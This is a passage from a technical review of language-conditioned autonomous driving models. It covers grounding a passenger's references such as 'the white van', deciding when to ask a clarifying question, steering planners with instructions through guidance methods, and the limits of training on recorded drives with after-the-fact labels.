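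A passenger may also name something the detector was not trained to recognize, such as a street sweeper. On nuScenes, *NOVA* (2026) raised the tracking score for unfamiliar categories from 2.20 to 22.41. On another dataset the score stayed below zero, mainly because the detector produced so many bad candidates. Boxes also leave out an object's shape. *A Coarse-to-Fine Approach to Multi-Modality 3D Occupancy Grounding* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links phrases to small occupied cubes of space instead, which could help with a van whose rear doors are open.

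### Two white vans

Suppose a passenger says "park behind the white van" when two white vans are parked on the right, 40 and 70 metres ahead. The scores below are invented. The softmax function, $p_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, converts them into shares that add up to 1.

| Candidate | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White van at 40 m | 6.2 | 53% |
| White van at 70 m | 6.0 | 43% |
| White car | 3.1 | 2% |
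| Blue van | 2.4 | 1% |

Choosing the highest score sends the car to the nearer van, with almost even odds of being wrong. Whether it should ask first depends on how bad a mistake would be. If $C_w$ is the cost of stopping at the wrong van and $C_q$ the cost of bothering the passenger with a question, the car should ask when

$$(1-p_{\max})\,C_w>C_q$$

If stopping in the wrong place is ten times as bad as asking the passenger a question, the car should ask whenever its best candidate has a probability below 90 per cent, as is the case here.

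If a driveway leaves no legal space behind the farther van, the passenger presumably doesn't mean that one. Dropping it raises the nearer van's share to 94 per cent, and the car can go ahead without asking. When the car does have to ask, its question should distinguish the vans, such as "The one by the crossing, or the one farther on?" The confirmation question in the system by Braoui and colleagues couldn't do this, because it can only propose a driving style or a stop.

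The car also has to ask which van the passenger means while it can still stop at the nearer one. At 30 kilometres an hour, with ordinary braking of 2 metres per second squared, it has to start braking within about two and a half seconds to stop just behind that van, which is hardly enough time for a question and an answer. If it starts slowing gently straight away, it takes about nine seconds to reach the same spot, and it can still drive on if the passenger meant the farther van.

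A candidate can get a high softmax share even when nothing fits the phrase. With no white van in view, the white car in this example would get 67 per cent, only because it is the better of two bad matches. PromptTrack and TSFormer instead give each candidate a separate probability. If two vans get high values, the phrase is ambiguous, and if no candidate does, the car should tell the passenger that it can't see a white van. With either method, the rule for asking works only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning that choices rated at 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten.

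### Forecasting what the ego vehicle will do

A forecasting model uses a map and each road user's recent movement to predict several possible paths for the next few seconds. Without an instruction, its forecast for the ego vehicle reflects what drivers typically do in that situation. An instruction should narrow the forecast to paths consistent with the passenger's request.

In *iMotion-LLM*, Felemban, Hroub and colleagues (2026) studied this with a system they first released in 2024. They sorted recorded trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into five directions: stationary, straight, right, left and left U-turn. For each scene, they then divided the possible instructions into the direction the recorded vehicle took, feasible alternatives and infeasible directions. Alternatives are feasible if they lead to lanes the vehicle could reach within eight seconds by speeding up by no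 more than 15 kilometres an hour, staying within the speed limit and covering at most 60 metres. The exception is "stationary", which is feasible if the vehicle is travelling at 65 kilometres an hour or less.

In iMotion-LLM, a scene encoder turns the map and each road user into vectors. A language model takes these vectors and the instruction, and produces a revised vector for the ego vehicle, a vector for the instruction and some text, which can include "[Accept]" or "[Reject]". A decoder combines these two vectors with the original vectors for the rest of the scene to generate several trajectories. In training, 70 per cent of the examples paired the recorded direction with the recorded path. The other 30 per cent used infeasible instructions, for which the model learned only to write a rejection. The model did not train on feasible alternatives to the recorded direction, because the recordings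 contain no paths for them.

The main measure is the percentage of generated trajectories that end in the requested direction.

| Model | Recorded direction | Feasible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GameFormer, no instruction | 66.9% | 15.2% |
| GameFormer with a direction label | 83.1% | 48.7% |
| MTR with a direction label | 64.3% | 52.2% |
| ProSim-Instruct, an earlier instructable model | 86.3% | 24.9% |
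| iMotion-LLM | 87.3% | 52.2% |

The right-hand column is the better test of control, because GameFormer takes the recorded direction two thirds of the time without any instruction. When instructed to take an alternative direction, iMotion-LLM does so about half the time, no more often than a forecasting model given a simple direction label. Felemban and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores on recorded directions may partly reflect bias from the recordings. The language model mostly contributes by handling freely worded requests and judging whether to accept them.

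The model followed instructions to go straight or turn about 70 per cent of the time when the recorded vehicle had done something else, but it followed instructions to be stationary only 17 per cent of the time. The measure may explain some of this shortfall, since a car that brakes to a halt from speed might not count as stationary, but a passenger who wants to stop needs a far higher rate.

iMotion-LLM accepted 97.3 per cent of the recorded directions and rejected 92.7 per cent of the infeasible ones. It accepted only 62.3 per cent of the feasible alternatives, so it turned down more than a third of the requests that were possible but differed from what the driver had done. It had only ever seen acceptance paired with the recorded direction, which is a likely cause.

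A separate experiment tested whether iMotion-LLM could distinguish safe from unsafe instructions when they were freely worded. GPT-4o mini wrote the instructions from lists of safe and unsafe behaviour for 14 kinds of traffic situation. iMotion-LLM classified 95 to 98 per cent correctly, but the wording often made the answer obvious, as in "speed up without stopping for the pedestrian crossing". The model's trajectories could still follow an instruction it had classified as unsafe. In one example, it classified a sudden stop on a crosswalk as unsafe, but one of its six trajectories made the stop. A system would have to use the classification to discard such trajectories.

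*Cartender* (2026), a newer driving model, handles infeasible instructions differently. It scores how compatible an instruction is with the scene and weakens the instruction's influence when the score is low. This cut the rate at which the model carried out infeasible instructions from 53.4 to 14.2 per cent. In a related test, however, it also cut the share of feasible requests carried out properly from 61.6 to 43.8 per cent. The car also does not tell the passenger that it is refusing, so the passenger may not know why nothing happened.

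Some of this ability may not need language training. *RetroMotion* (2025) reports that a model trained only on ordinary motion forecasting can follow a given goal and adapt simple directional instructions to the scene.

### Other road users cannot hear the passenger

A passenger's wish should change the forecast for other traffic only through what the ego vehicle visibly does. Let $y_0$ be the ego vehicle's path, $y_{1:N}$ the paths of the other road users, $c$ the scene and $\ell$ the instruction. Then the joint forecast should split up as

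$$p(y_0,y_{1:N}\mid c,\ell)=p(y_0\mid c,\ell)\;p(y_{1:N}\mid c,y_0)$$

The last factor omits the instruction $\ell$ because other drivers react when the car indicates or edges over, but don't know what its passenger said. If the factor included $\ell$, a model could make a request look feasible by forecasting that other drivers will make room.

Suppose a passenger says "move left now" while a van in the left lane is 10 metres behind and closing at 3 metres per second. The lane change looks safe if the van is predicted to slow down, but if the van keeps its speed, it will close the gap in just over three seconds.

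Leaving $\ell$ out doesn't completely remove the danger. Human drivers tend to change lanes when someone has already left them a gap, so lane changes and yielding occur together in recordings. A model trained on these recordings can learn to predict that traffic will yield whenever the ego vehicle moves over, even when a human driver would have waited. One safeguard is to also check the plan against a second forecast in which the van holds its speed.

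*INTERACT* (2026), which involves no language, shows how to compute the last factor. Its forecasting model generates everyone's movement in short steps. Before each new step, the system replaces the ego vehicle's last predicted movement with the one from a candidate plan. The other vehicles can therefore respond to what the ego vehicle has done so far, but not to what it will do next. The system does this for all candidate plans in parallel. The system could use a passenger's instruction to choose among the plans without using the instruction to forecast other traffic.

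iMotion-LLM partly keeps to this separation, because the vectors for other road users bypass its language model. But its designers built it to control one vehicle, and it does worse when it has to predict several. Its definition of feasibility concerns lanes, speed and distance, not gaps in traffic, so a left turn can count as feasible while a stream of oncoming cars blocks it.

### From the wrong van to the wrong stop

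Most of these systems do not pass their output to a planner. The original Talk2Car task, ThinkDeeper, NuGrounding and TSFormer all end with a box around an object. PromptTrack also predicts where the object will go. iMotion-LLM generates paths for the ego vehicle, but Felemban and colleagues tested them on recorded drives and consider the system better suited to offline uses such as simulation, because language models are slow to run. DME-Driver, described earlier, passes text to a planner, but the text does not come from a passenger.

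Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Talk2Car in *Vision and Language*, arguing that finding the right object does not establish that the car will move safely. In their planning experiments, passenger-style instructions tied to things in the scene reduced rare but severe failures. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) found that instructions mentioning other road users improved predicted trajectories more than instructions that mentioned only fixed objects or nothing in the scene. However, it is doubtful that current models understand such references, because the four models tested in *doPlan* (2026) had about the same trajectory error with the passenger's actual instruction as with an unrelated instruction from another scene.

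Where a planner does depend on grounding, a grounding error affects every later step. Suppose there are two white vans ahead, and the passenger means the nearer one but the car picks the other. The prediction system then checks whether the farther van is about to leave, the planner treats the nearer van as an obstacle to pass, and the car stops 30 metres too far on. A planner that averaged the two vans' positions, weighted by probability, would do no better, since it would aim for a point roughly midway between them.

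The rule for asking doesn't protect against objects the detector misses. If a passing lorry hides the nearer van, the farther one's share rises from 43 to 92 per cent, which is above the 90 per cent threshold, so the car drives past the correct van without asking. PromptTrack's low recall suggests that missed objects are common, at least for systems that rely on cameras.

The harm from matching a phrase to the wrong object depends on the request. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017), a study of robots that follow spoken-style commands, found that route directions tolerate mismatched objects better than commands to pick something up. If there is only one turning, a car may follow "Turn left after the white van" correctly even if it identifies the wrong van. The same mistake with "Park behind the white van" puts the car in the wrong place, and the planner's collision checks will not catch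 the error because parking there is safe.

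## Language inside end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model can take an instruction such as "park behind the white van" as input alongside the camera images and output a trajectory, without a separate component that first draws a box round the van. The model links the words to the scene somewhere in its internal features, so there is no separate grounding step that can pass a mistake on to a planner. But engineers also lose the step where they could check which van the car had picked, and the trajectory is often the only evidence that the words had any effect.

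### A sentence in the prompt

The simplest method is to leave the model as it is and add the passenger's words to its prompt. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) tried this in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, using OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model that relies on a general vision-language model. OpenEMMA takes front-camera images and the car's recent motion, then prompts the vision-language model to describe the scene, list the most important road users and state the car's intended action. It then predicts ten steps of speed and curvature, which give a path. The researchers changed only the scene-description prompt, adding the passenger's words and an instruction to prioritize them unless they were unsafe.

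The instructions came from doScenes, a dataset whose annotators watched nuScenes clips and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to get the motion they saw. Many of the 849 test scenes had instructions from several annotators, so the results include the average, best and worst instruction for each scene.

| Input | ADE, all scenes | ADE without the roughly 20 worst scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6,201 m | 2.88 m |
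| Average instruction | 78.5 m | 2.93 m |
| Best instruction per scene | 10.0 m | 2.73 m |
| Worst instruction per scene | 151.4 m | 3.11 m |

Across all scenes, the average instruction cut the error by 98.7 per cent. But about 20 scenes, with errors of roughly 250 kilometres each, account for nearly all of the original error. A car cannot travel that far in a few seconds, so a simple plausibility check could have caught these predictions without a passenger's help. In many of the scenes the car should have stayed still, and an instruction to wait helped the model predict that.

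Without those scenes, the average instruction made the predictions slightly worse. Only the best instruction for each scene improved on using none, by 5.1 per cent, which Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues attribute to good phrasing. However, the model's output varies from run to run, so picking the run with the lowest error would produce some improvement even if the wording made no difference. A fairer comparison would also run the model several times without an instruction and keep the best result.

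The averages for different kinds of instruction avoid this problem. Instructions of up to four words raised the error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres, while those of nine to 12 words lowered it from 2.92 to 2.89. Instructions that mentioned nothing in the scene, such as "Go straight", raised it from 3.01 to 3.40 metres, while those that mentioned something moving, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.83 to 2.76. The improvements are too small to mean much, but the increases in error are a concern because nearly two thirds of doScenes annotations mention nothing in the scene, and passengers probably talk that way too.

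Language did improve some individual plans. In one scene, the model planned a left turn into oncoming traffic until it received the instruction "Go straight when the stoplight turns green." The vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters, is old and small by current standards, and the researchers expect stronger ones to respond better. It also took about 20 minutes per clip, which is far too slow for use in a car.

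### Words and sensor data in one sequence

A general model has never learned how an instruction should affect steering. In 2024, Shao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LMDrive*, trained that connection directly and tested it in closed loop, which earlier driving systems built on large language models had not done. LMDrive works in five steps:

1. A vision encoder combines four camera views with lidar and turns each frame into about 400 vectors, or tokens, that describe the surroundings, the likely path and the traffic light.
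2. A small network called a Q-Former compresses these to four tokens per frame, because carrying out one instruction can take hundreds of frames.
3. An adapter converts the four tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the instruction together with the tokens from the current frame and earlier ones, up to a fixed limit.
4. A second adapter turns the language model's output into points for the car to drive through and a flag that indicates whether the instruction is complete.
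5. Two controllers convert the points into steering, throttle and brake.

The researchers first trained the vision encoder on about 3 million frames from the CARLA simulator to detect objects, read traffic lights and predict a path. They then froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the Q-Former and the adapters on 64,000 clips with instructions. ChatGPT generated eight wordings for each of the 56 instructions.

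The completion flag lets the system recognise when an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction" is over. Shao and colleagues also used it to teach the model to refuse dangerous instructions. Some training clips contained one, such as a change to the left lane on a single-lane road, and the labels marked it as completed after about a second. The model could learn from these clips to drop such requests, but the flag is the same whether the car has refused a request or carried it out, so the passenger can't use it to tell which has happened.

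On routes longer than 500 metres, the best version had a driving score of 36.2 and completed 46.5 per cent of the route on average. Without separate training for the vision encoder, the score fell to 16.9. In the comparison of language models, the version with a randomly initialised model scored only 10.7.

When the system received warnings such as "Watch for walkers up front" at dangerous moments, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre and red-light violations from 0.92 to 0.50. These figures are better evidence that words influenced the driving than a small change in ADE, because they measure what happened after the car acted. However, a warning supplies information that perception may have missed, so these results don't show whether the car will follow a passenger's wish.

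### One model instructing another

AD-H, described earlier, outscored LMDrive by having a larger model write commands for a smaller one. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does the same, but without AD-H's fixed list of phrases. Its high-level model takes the front-camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a routing command. It reasons about the scene in text, then writes a "meta-action", such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction". The low-level model receives the image and the meta-action, and outputs points for the car to drive through.

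The low-level model doesn't receive the original command or the reasoning, so the meta-action has to convey everything the passenger wanted. AD-H's controller, by contrast, also received the original command.

To train both levels, the researchers needed descriptions that closely matched the recorded motion. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model, an image with the car's future path drawn on it and asked what the car was doing. In a second query, they supplied the car's speed and heading over time, and Gemini added details such as how hard the car accelerated or how far it drifted.

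On Bench2Drive, SteerVLA had a driving score of 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, an earlier vision-language-action model. With SimLingo's original descriptions, SteerVLA's two-level design scored 88.81, so more than half of the gain came without the new labels. Some of the gain may reflect size, since SteerVLA uses two networks and SimLingo uses one, all built on the same 1-billion-parameter model. Each decision took 2.51 seconds. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a real car at 30 kilometres an hour would travel 21 metres in that time.

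The 2026 system takes routing commands, not free passenger speech. *A Steerable Vision-Language-Action Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gao, Glossop and colleagues, describes an earlier version that did accept remarks from passengers. In CARLA, it turned more slowly in response to "I am carrying a cup of coffee, go slowly" and more sharply for a passenger in a rush to get to work. The researchers gave no success rate for these demonstrations. They did measure how well the low-level model followed meta-actions on real recorded drives, using ADE and people who judged the trajectories without knowing which version had produced them.

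| Language input | ADE over 3 seconds | Followed, all types | Followed, turns | Followed, speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 m | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Original descriptions | 1.77 m | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Refined descriptions | 1.75 m | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Refining the descriptions changed the ADE by only 2 centimetres but more than doubled the number of turns that followed the instruction. The samples are small, but a difference of eight in 20 is probably not luck. ADE can evidently fail to reflect most of an improvement in following instructions.

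In a further test, Gemini wrote the meta-action itself from a passenger-style remark and a routing command. The ADE was 1.89 metres, which preserves about a third of the benefit of the refined descriptions. This result may overstate the benefit, because Gemini had also generated the remarks from descriptions of what the recorded car did.

### Predicting the view as well as the path

A recorded trajectory gives a model very little to learn from. In *Vega*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model of the same name on trajectories of eight steps, each with two numbers for the change in position and one for the change in heading. The input is four camera images and a sentence. The researchers argue that this imbalance between input and output makes it hard to learn how an instruction relates to the right movement, so they also train Vega to predict the camera image at the end of the manoeuvre.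 An image contains far more values than a trajectory, and the view after a left turn differs from the view after going straight.

Vega processes the past images, the instruction, the planned movement and the future image in that order, and each part can draw only on the parts before it. It generates the movement by diffusion, starting from noise, then generates the image the same way, with the finished movement as an input. It learns both tasks at once in training. Predicting the image from a noisy movement would be misleading, so each training sequence contains a noisy copy of the movement for the model to clean up and a clean copy for the image to depend on. Because the movement comes first, a car could skip generating the image.

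The training set, InstructScene, covers about 100,000 scenes from NAVSIM. A vision-language model with 72 billion parameters wrote the instructions after receiving the frames that showed what the driver did next. The model estimated the car's own motion poorly, so simple rules based on speed and turning were used to correct it.

In a comparison on NAVSIM, Vega scored 77.9 with image prediction and 51.8 without it. Predicting a randomly chosen future frame gave a score of 77.3. The full model scored 87.9, while a more conventional vision-language-action model trained on the same instructions scored about 60.

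These results are good evidence that predicting images helps a model learn to drive. They don't establish that the model follows instructions, because a high NAVSIM score, as noted earlier, is little evidence of that. The instructions for Vega's test scenes also came from what the human driver did next, so they hint at a good path. Zuo and colleagues give examples in which Vega produces different paths and matching images for different instructions in the same scene, but they don't report how often this works.

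### A correction to a finished planner

At the opposite extreme from Vega, Yang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *NudgeVAD*, leave the planner untouched and use language only to correct its output. Their planner is VAD, an end-to-end model of the same generation as UniAD. VAD predicts three trajectories, for left, right and straight on, and a navigation command selects one. NudgeVAD adds a correction to it:

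$$\hat Y=f(S,c)+g(e,t)$$

Here $f$ is the frozen planner, $S$ the sensor data and other driving inputs, $c$ the command, $e$ the planner's internal vector for the ego vehicle and $t$ the passenger's sentence. A language model converts the sentence into two vectors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift $e$:

$$\tilde e=\gamma\odot e+\beta$$

A small network turns $\tilde e$ into a correction for each of 12 points over six seconds. Training starts with $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and a correction of zero, so at first the car drives exactly as VAD would. VAD stays frozen, so any later difference from its driving comes from the added branch.

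The researchers tested this on doScenes with two kinds of navigation command. For one, they inferred a sensible command from the map and the car's past motion; for the other, they chose randomly among the three options in both training and testing.

| Navigation command | System | ADE over 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | VAD with extra training, no language | 2.729 m |
| Reliable | The same planner with NudgeVAD | 2.726 m |
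| Random | VAD with extra training, no language | 3.118 m |
| Random | NudgeVAD with the sentence removed | 3.166 m |
| Random | NudgeVAD with the sentence | 2.806 m |

The sentence improved the result by 3 millimetres when the command was reliable, since "turn left at the lights" adds little that affects the path if the command is already "left". When the command was random, the sentence was the only source of the direction, and it recovered about four fifths of what the planner had lost.

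The choice of baseline also affects whether language appears to help. Extra training alone cut VAD's error by 42 centimetres, whereas adding NudgeVAD to VAD before that training cut it by 19 centimetres, from 3.146 to 2.957 metres.

A passenger's instruction can still include details that no navigation command can, such as which van to park behind. Either the doScenes instructions contain too few of these details to affect the average, or ADE doesn't capture their effect. Yang and colleagues found that a lower ADE did not always mean better compliance with the instruction. Their experiment also doesn't cover a passenger who says "turn left" when the navigation command is to go straight, because reliable commands normally agree with the instruction and the model learns to ignore random ones.

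How language enters the planner also affects the result. With random commands, a correction without the rescaling step had an error of 3.170 metres, slightly worse than the planner with no language. Separately, Greer and colleagues fed a planner general vision-language features of the whole scene and found no improvement in accuracy.

### Turning up an instruction

A model can also respond to an instruction in the right direction but too weakly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, trace this to the usual training objective of staying close to recorded paths. In most recordings, the lanes and traffic already suggest where the car will go, so a model can predict a path close to the recorded one while ignoring the command. In the extreme case, the command doesn't change the prediction at all.

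Classifier-free guidance, which researchers developed for image generators, can make an instruction count for more. During training, developers blank out the instruction in some examples, so that a single network learns to predict with and without it. In use, the network runs both ways and the system combines the results:

$$y_w=y_\varnothing+w\,(y_c-y_\varnothing)$$

Here $y_\varnothing$ is the prediction without the instruction, $y_c$ the prediction with it and $w$ the guidance weight.

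The formula follows from a way of ranking trajectories. Let $x$ be the scene and $c$ the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(y\mid x,c)/p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(c\mid x,y)$, the probability of the instruction given the trajectory $y$. The ratio therefore measures how well the trajectory fits the instruction. Guidance raises it to the power $w$:

$$p_w(y)\propto p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x,c)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{w}$$

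Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_w(y)=\log p(y\mid x)+w\,\big[\log p(y\mid x,c)-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Diffusion models work with the slopes of such logarithms, so they can apply this combination directly at each step. For a model that outputs a single trajectory, suppose the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, centred on $y_\varnothing$ and $y_c$. Then $p_w$ is a bell curve of the same width, centred on the $y_w$ in the first formula.

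In this example, which uses invented numbers, a passenger asks to move into the left lane, whose centre is 3.5 metres away. The model predicts that in a few seconds the car will be 0.2 metres further left without the instruction and 1.2 metres further left with it. The last column shows what happens if the prediction with the instruction is 0.2 metres too large.

| Weight $w$ | Calculation | Shift to the left | Shift with the error |
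|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 + 0 × 1.0 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 | 0.2 + 1 × 1.0 | 1.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 3 | 0.2 + 3 × 1.0 | 3.2 m | 3.8 m |

A weight of 0 ignores the passenger, 1 gives the model's ordinary response, and 3 nearly completes the lane change. But the weight of 3 also turns an error of 0.2 metres into one of 0.6. If the two predictions have errors $\varepsilon_\varnothing$ and $\varepsilon_c$, the error after guidance is

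$$\varepsilon_w=w\,\varepsilon_c-(w-1)\,\varepsilon_\varnothing$$

Guidance does not amplify an error that both predictions share, so if both misplace the lane by 0.2 metres, the guided path is also off by 0.2 metres. But it multiplies every difference between the two predictions, whether it comes from the passenger's intent or from the model's mistakes. For instance, if "left" mostly accompanied junction turns in the training data, the difference might include unwanted braking, which a weight of 3 would also triple.

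A large weight can also move the car's path beyond both predictions. A motorcyclist 3 metres to the left might be clear of the predicted paths at 0.2 and 1.2 metres but directly in the guided path at 3.2 metres, so collision checks have to come after guidance. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a weight of 3 worked best, while weights above 5 led to abrupt steering and hard braking. Cartender reduces an instruction's influence when it doesn't suit the scene.

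### A stored shift instead of a second pass

Running the network twice nearly doubles the time per decision. Latent-Centroid Steering avoids the second run by using an average that the developers compute in advance. They pass the training examples through the network and record its internal features just before it predicts a path. For each command $c$, they average the features of all examples with that command to get $\mu_c$, and they average the features of all examples to get $\mu_g$. While driving, the system adds a small part of the difference to the features $z_c$ for the current scene and command:

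$$z'=z_c+\gamma\,(\mu_c-\mu_g)$$

The best value of $\gamma$ was 0.1. At 0.3, the share of routes completed successfully on Bench2Drive fell from 71.2 to 68.2 per cent. The main comparison averages three training runs and includes the spread between runs for the success rate.

| Method | Driving score | Success rate | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, no guidance | 86.1 | 65.8 ± 3.9% | 295 ms |
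| Guidance applied to the trajectory | 86.9 | 70.6 ± 2.4% | 522 ms |
| Guidance applied to internal features | 87.1 | 70.9 ± 2.2% | 564 ms |
| Latent-Centroid Steering | 87.2 | 71.2 ± 1.2% | 286 ms |

All three forms of guidance raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points. The differences among them were smaller than the spread between runs, so the main advantage of the stored shift is speed. On nuScenes, the stored shift also reduced the average distance to the recorded path from 0.90 to 0.85 metres.

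However, the stored shift does not quite isolate the command's effect, because the averages $\mu_c$ and $\mu_g$ come from different sets of scenes. Classifier-free guidance compares two predictions for the same scene, so the scene largely cancels out. Drivers mostly receive "turn left" near junctions, so the shift for that command probably also encodes being near a junction. That may be harmless when a route planner issues the command at the right place, but a passenger may say "left" somewhere unusual.

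The method also needs a short list of commands, with many examples of each. Hu and colleagues used six on Bench2Drive, covering turns, lane changes, going straight and following the road. The method has no stored average for an instruction like "park behind the white van", and the researchers leave complex instructions to future work. Ordinary two-pass guidance doesn't have this limit, because it can compare predictions made with and without a given sentence, whatever the sentence is.

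### Text input in NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of openly available driving models, accepts text at a much larger scale. *LLM Info* (2026), the company's overview of the family, describes a vision-language model that reasons about the scene in words, combined with a diffusion model that generates the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 came out in March 2026 and Alpamayo 2 Super in August.

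| | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, language and trajectory parts | 8.2 and 2.3 billion | 32 and 2.3 billion |
| Cameras | Four by default | Six in the published examples |
| Other inputs | Recent motion, text | Recent motion, text |
| Trajectory | 64 points over 6.4 seconds | 64 points over 6.4 seconds |
| Text output | Reasoning, answers to questions | Reasoning, answers, meta-actions, object locations |
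| Driving video in training | 80,000 hours | About 115,000 hours |

The text goes in alongside the video and the motion history. The language part then writes an explanation of the manoeuvre and its causes, and the trajectory part generates a path from the resulting internal features. An instruction can therefore influence the reasoning before any path exists. The trajectory part works with acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ instead of positions. Speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and position $(x,y)$ follow from

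$$\dot v=a,\qquad \dot\theta=\kappa v,\qquad \dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta$$

Under these equations, the car can move only in the direction it is facing, so it has to steer into the next lane.

NVIDIA's documents are less specific about what a passenger can say. The model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists "user commands and navigation guidance" as text inputs and Talk2Car among the public training datasets. The overview describes text-guided planning as conditioning the trajectory on natural-language navigation commands. Neither document explains whether the model can keep following an instruction such as "stay behind the bus until the junction". The newer model's card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), mentions classifier-free guidance as an optional setting.

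The published benchmarks cover driving, reasoning and answering questions, but not following instructions. In the overview, the two models have almost the same open-loop error, at 0.916 and 0.911 metres for the closest of six trajectories. Their closed-loop scores are 1.37 and 1.50, with overlapping error ranges. The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 lists an error of 1.11 metres and a closed-loop score of 0.81. The test sets differ in size between the two documents, so the figures are hard to compare.

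NVIDIA intends these models to run in the cloud as teacher models, which developers use to train smaller models for the car. A passenger's request would then go to the smaller model, which would have to learn to follow instructions as well as to drive.

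## Training data for following instructions

Driving models mostly learn by copying recorded drivers, and they can come close to the recorded path while ignoring the instruction. This happens because a car passes through each moment of traffic only once, so each recorded scene has a single action and an instruction that matches it.

### One scene, one recorded action

Suppose a driver overtakes a slow truck, and the training example contains the camera images, the recorded path and the instruction "overtake the truck". A model that follows the instruction would produce the recorded path, but so would one that ignores the text and overtakes slow vehicles whenever the next lane is free.

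| Instruction | Recorded driver | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overtake the truck" | Overtakes | Overtakes | Overtakes |
| "Stay behind the truck" | No recording | Overtakes | Stays behind |

Training compares each model's output with what the recorded driver did, so it covers only the first row, where both models are right. The second row would distinguish the models, but it has no recording because the driver couldn't both overtake the truck and stay behind it. Recording more driving doesn't help, since each new scene also contains only one action. *Cartender* makes the same point about a third kind of model, which obeys every instruction even when the road doesn't allow it. This model also fits the recordings, because no recorded driver ever carried out an impossible request.

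Recordings can still teach a model to use language if similar scenes recur with different actions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the limit in terms of information. For a view $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$,

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the view reveals. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the view. If half the recorded drivers at a junction turn left and half go straight, that uncertainty is one bit. If 95 per cent turn left, it drops to 0.29 bits, and a model that always turns left is rarely wrong. If everyone turns left, it is zero, and the model can't learn anything about the instruction by copying the drivers.

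Lian and colleagues, who work on robot arms, tested how much instructions matter by training a model without them. In three of the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, each scene goes with a single task. The model without instructions succeeded in 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 per cent of attempts on these parts, compared with 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 per cent for a model that received instructions. In the fourth part, the same bowls, stove and drawer go with several tasks, such as putting a bowl on the stove or in the drawer. Success there was 9.8 per cent without instructions and 97.4 per cent with them. Evidently, ordinary imitation learning does teach a model to use language when the data give it no other way to identify the task.

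Driving recordings of a junction include different turns, but a car's lane, speed and heading often reveal what the driver is about to do. *Cartender* describes a check that swaps instructions between scenes, keeps the recorded paths and measures whether a released model's training error rises. For LMDrive, the error rose by only 0.011. For SimLingo, which trained on several actions per scene, it rose by 0.232 for the route and 1.289 for the speed. Another check is to delete the instruction. This moved SimLingo's predicted path by 2.5 metres, but that of Qwen-Drive, an open driving model with 4 billion parameters, by only 6 centimetres. The models ran on different data, and the testers had added Qwen-Drive's instruction input, so the differences between models are only suggestive.

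### Labels written after the drive

In most real driving datasets, people or models write the instructions after seeing what the car did. One example is *doScenes* (Roy, Perisetla and colleagues, 2024), which several of the experiments above used. Five annotators applied a "taxi test" to 1,000 clips, asking what a passenger would have told a taxi driver. They could write several instructions for each clip, or none if the driver would have done the same anyway, as when waiting at a red light.

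The blank answers matter because passengers need to speak only when the car would otherwise not do what they want, which is the less common case. In a later version of the dataset, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues counted 3,924 annotations, of which 1,423 (36 per cent) contained an instruction the car could act on.

Annotators also know how the clip ends. One label reads "Turn left, then slow down and turn slightly right to avoid road obstruction." A passenger asking for the left turn might not have seen the obstruction yet. The label also has no natural timestamp, since the clip shows when the car turned but not when a passenger would have spoken. Roy and colleagues call their labels "only a proxy for a true signal". They warn that the labels describe where the car goes but include little about how it drives, so a model trained on them may not respond to requests about speed or style.

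Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, set out what such a label can and can't teach. Let $S$ be the scene, $A$ the recorded action and $L'$ a label that somebody wrote afterwards. The operator "do" stands for setting the label by hand, as in an experiment:

$$P(A\mid \mathrm{do}(L'=\ell'),S)=P(A\mid S)$$

$$P(A\mid L'=\ell',S)\ne P(A\mid S)\quad\text{in general}$$

Changing the label on a recorded left turn to "turn right" doesn't change the drive, but someone who reads the label "turn left" can guess that the car turned left. Training uses this correlation between labels and drives, while a passenger needs the model to respond as if words caused actions. The model may still learn to do so, because the label's lack of effect applies to the recorded driver and not to the model, but training on such labels doesn't guarantee it.

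### Instructions spoken before the drive

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also recorded instructions as people and navigation apps gave them. Their equipment synchronises a front camera, satellite positioning and a microphone. An instruction becomes active when the speaker finishes it and stays active until the car completes the manoeuvre or the same source gives a new instruction. Each training example therefore contains only what the driver could have seen and heard by that moment in the drive.

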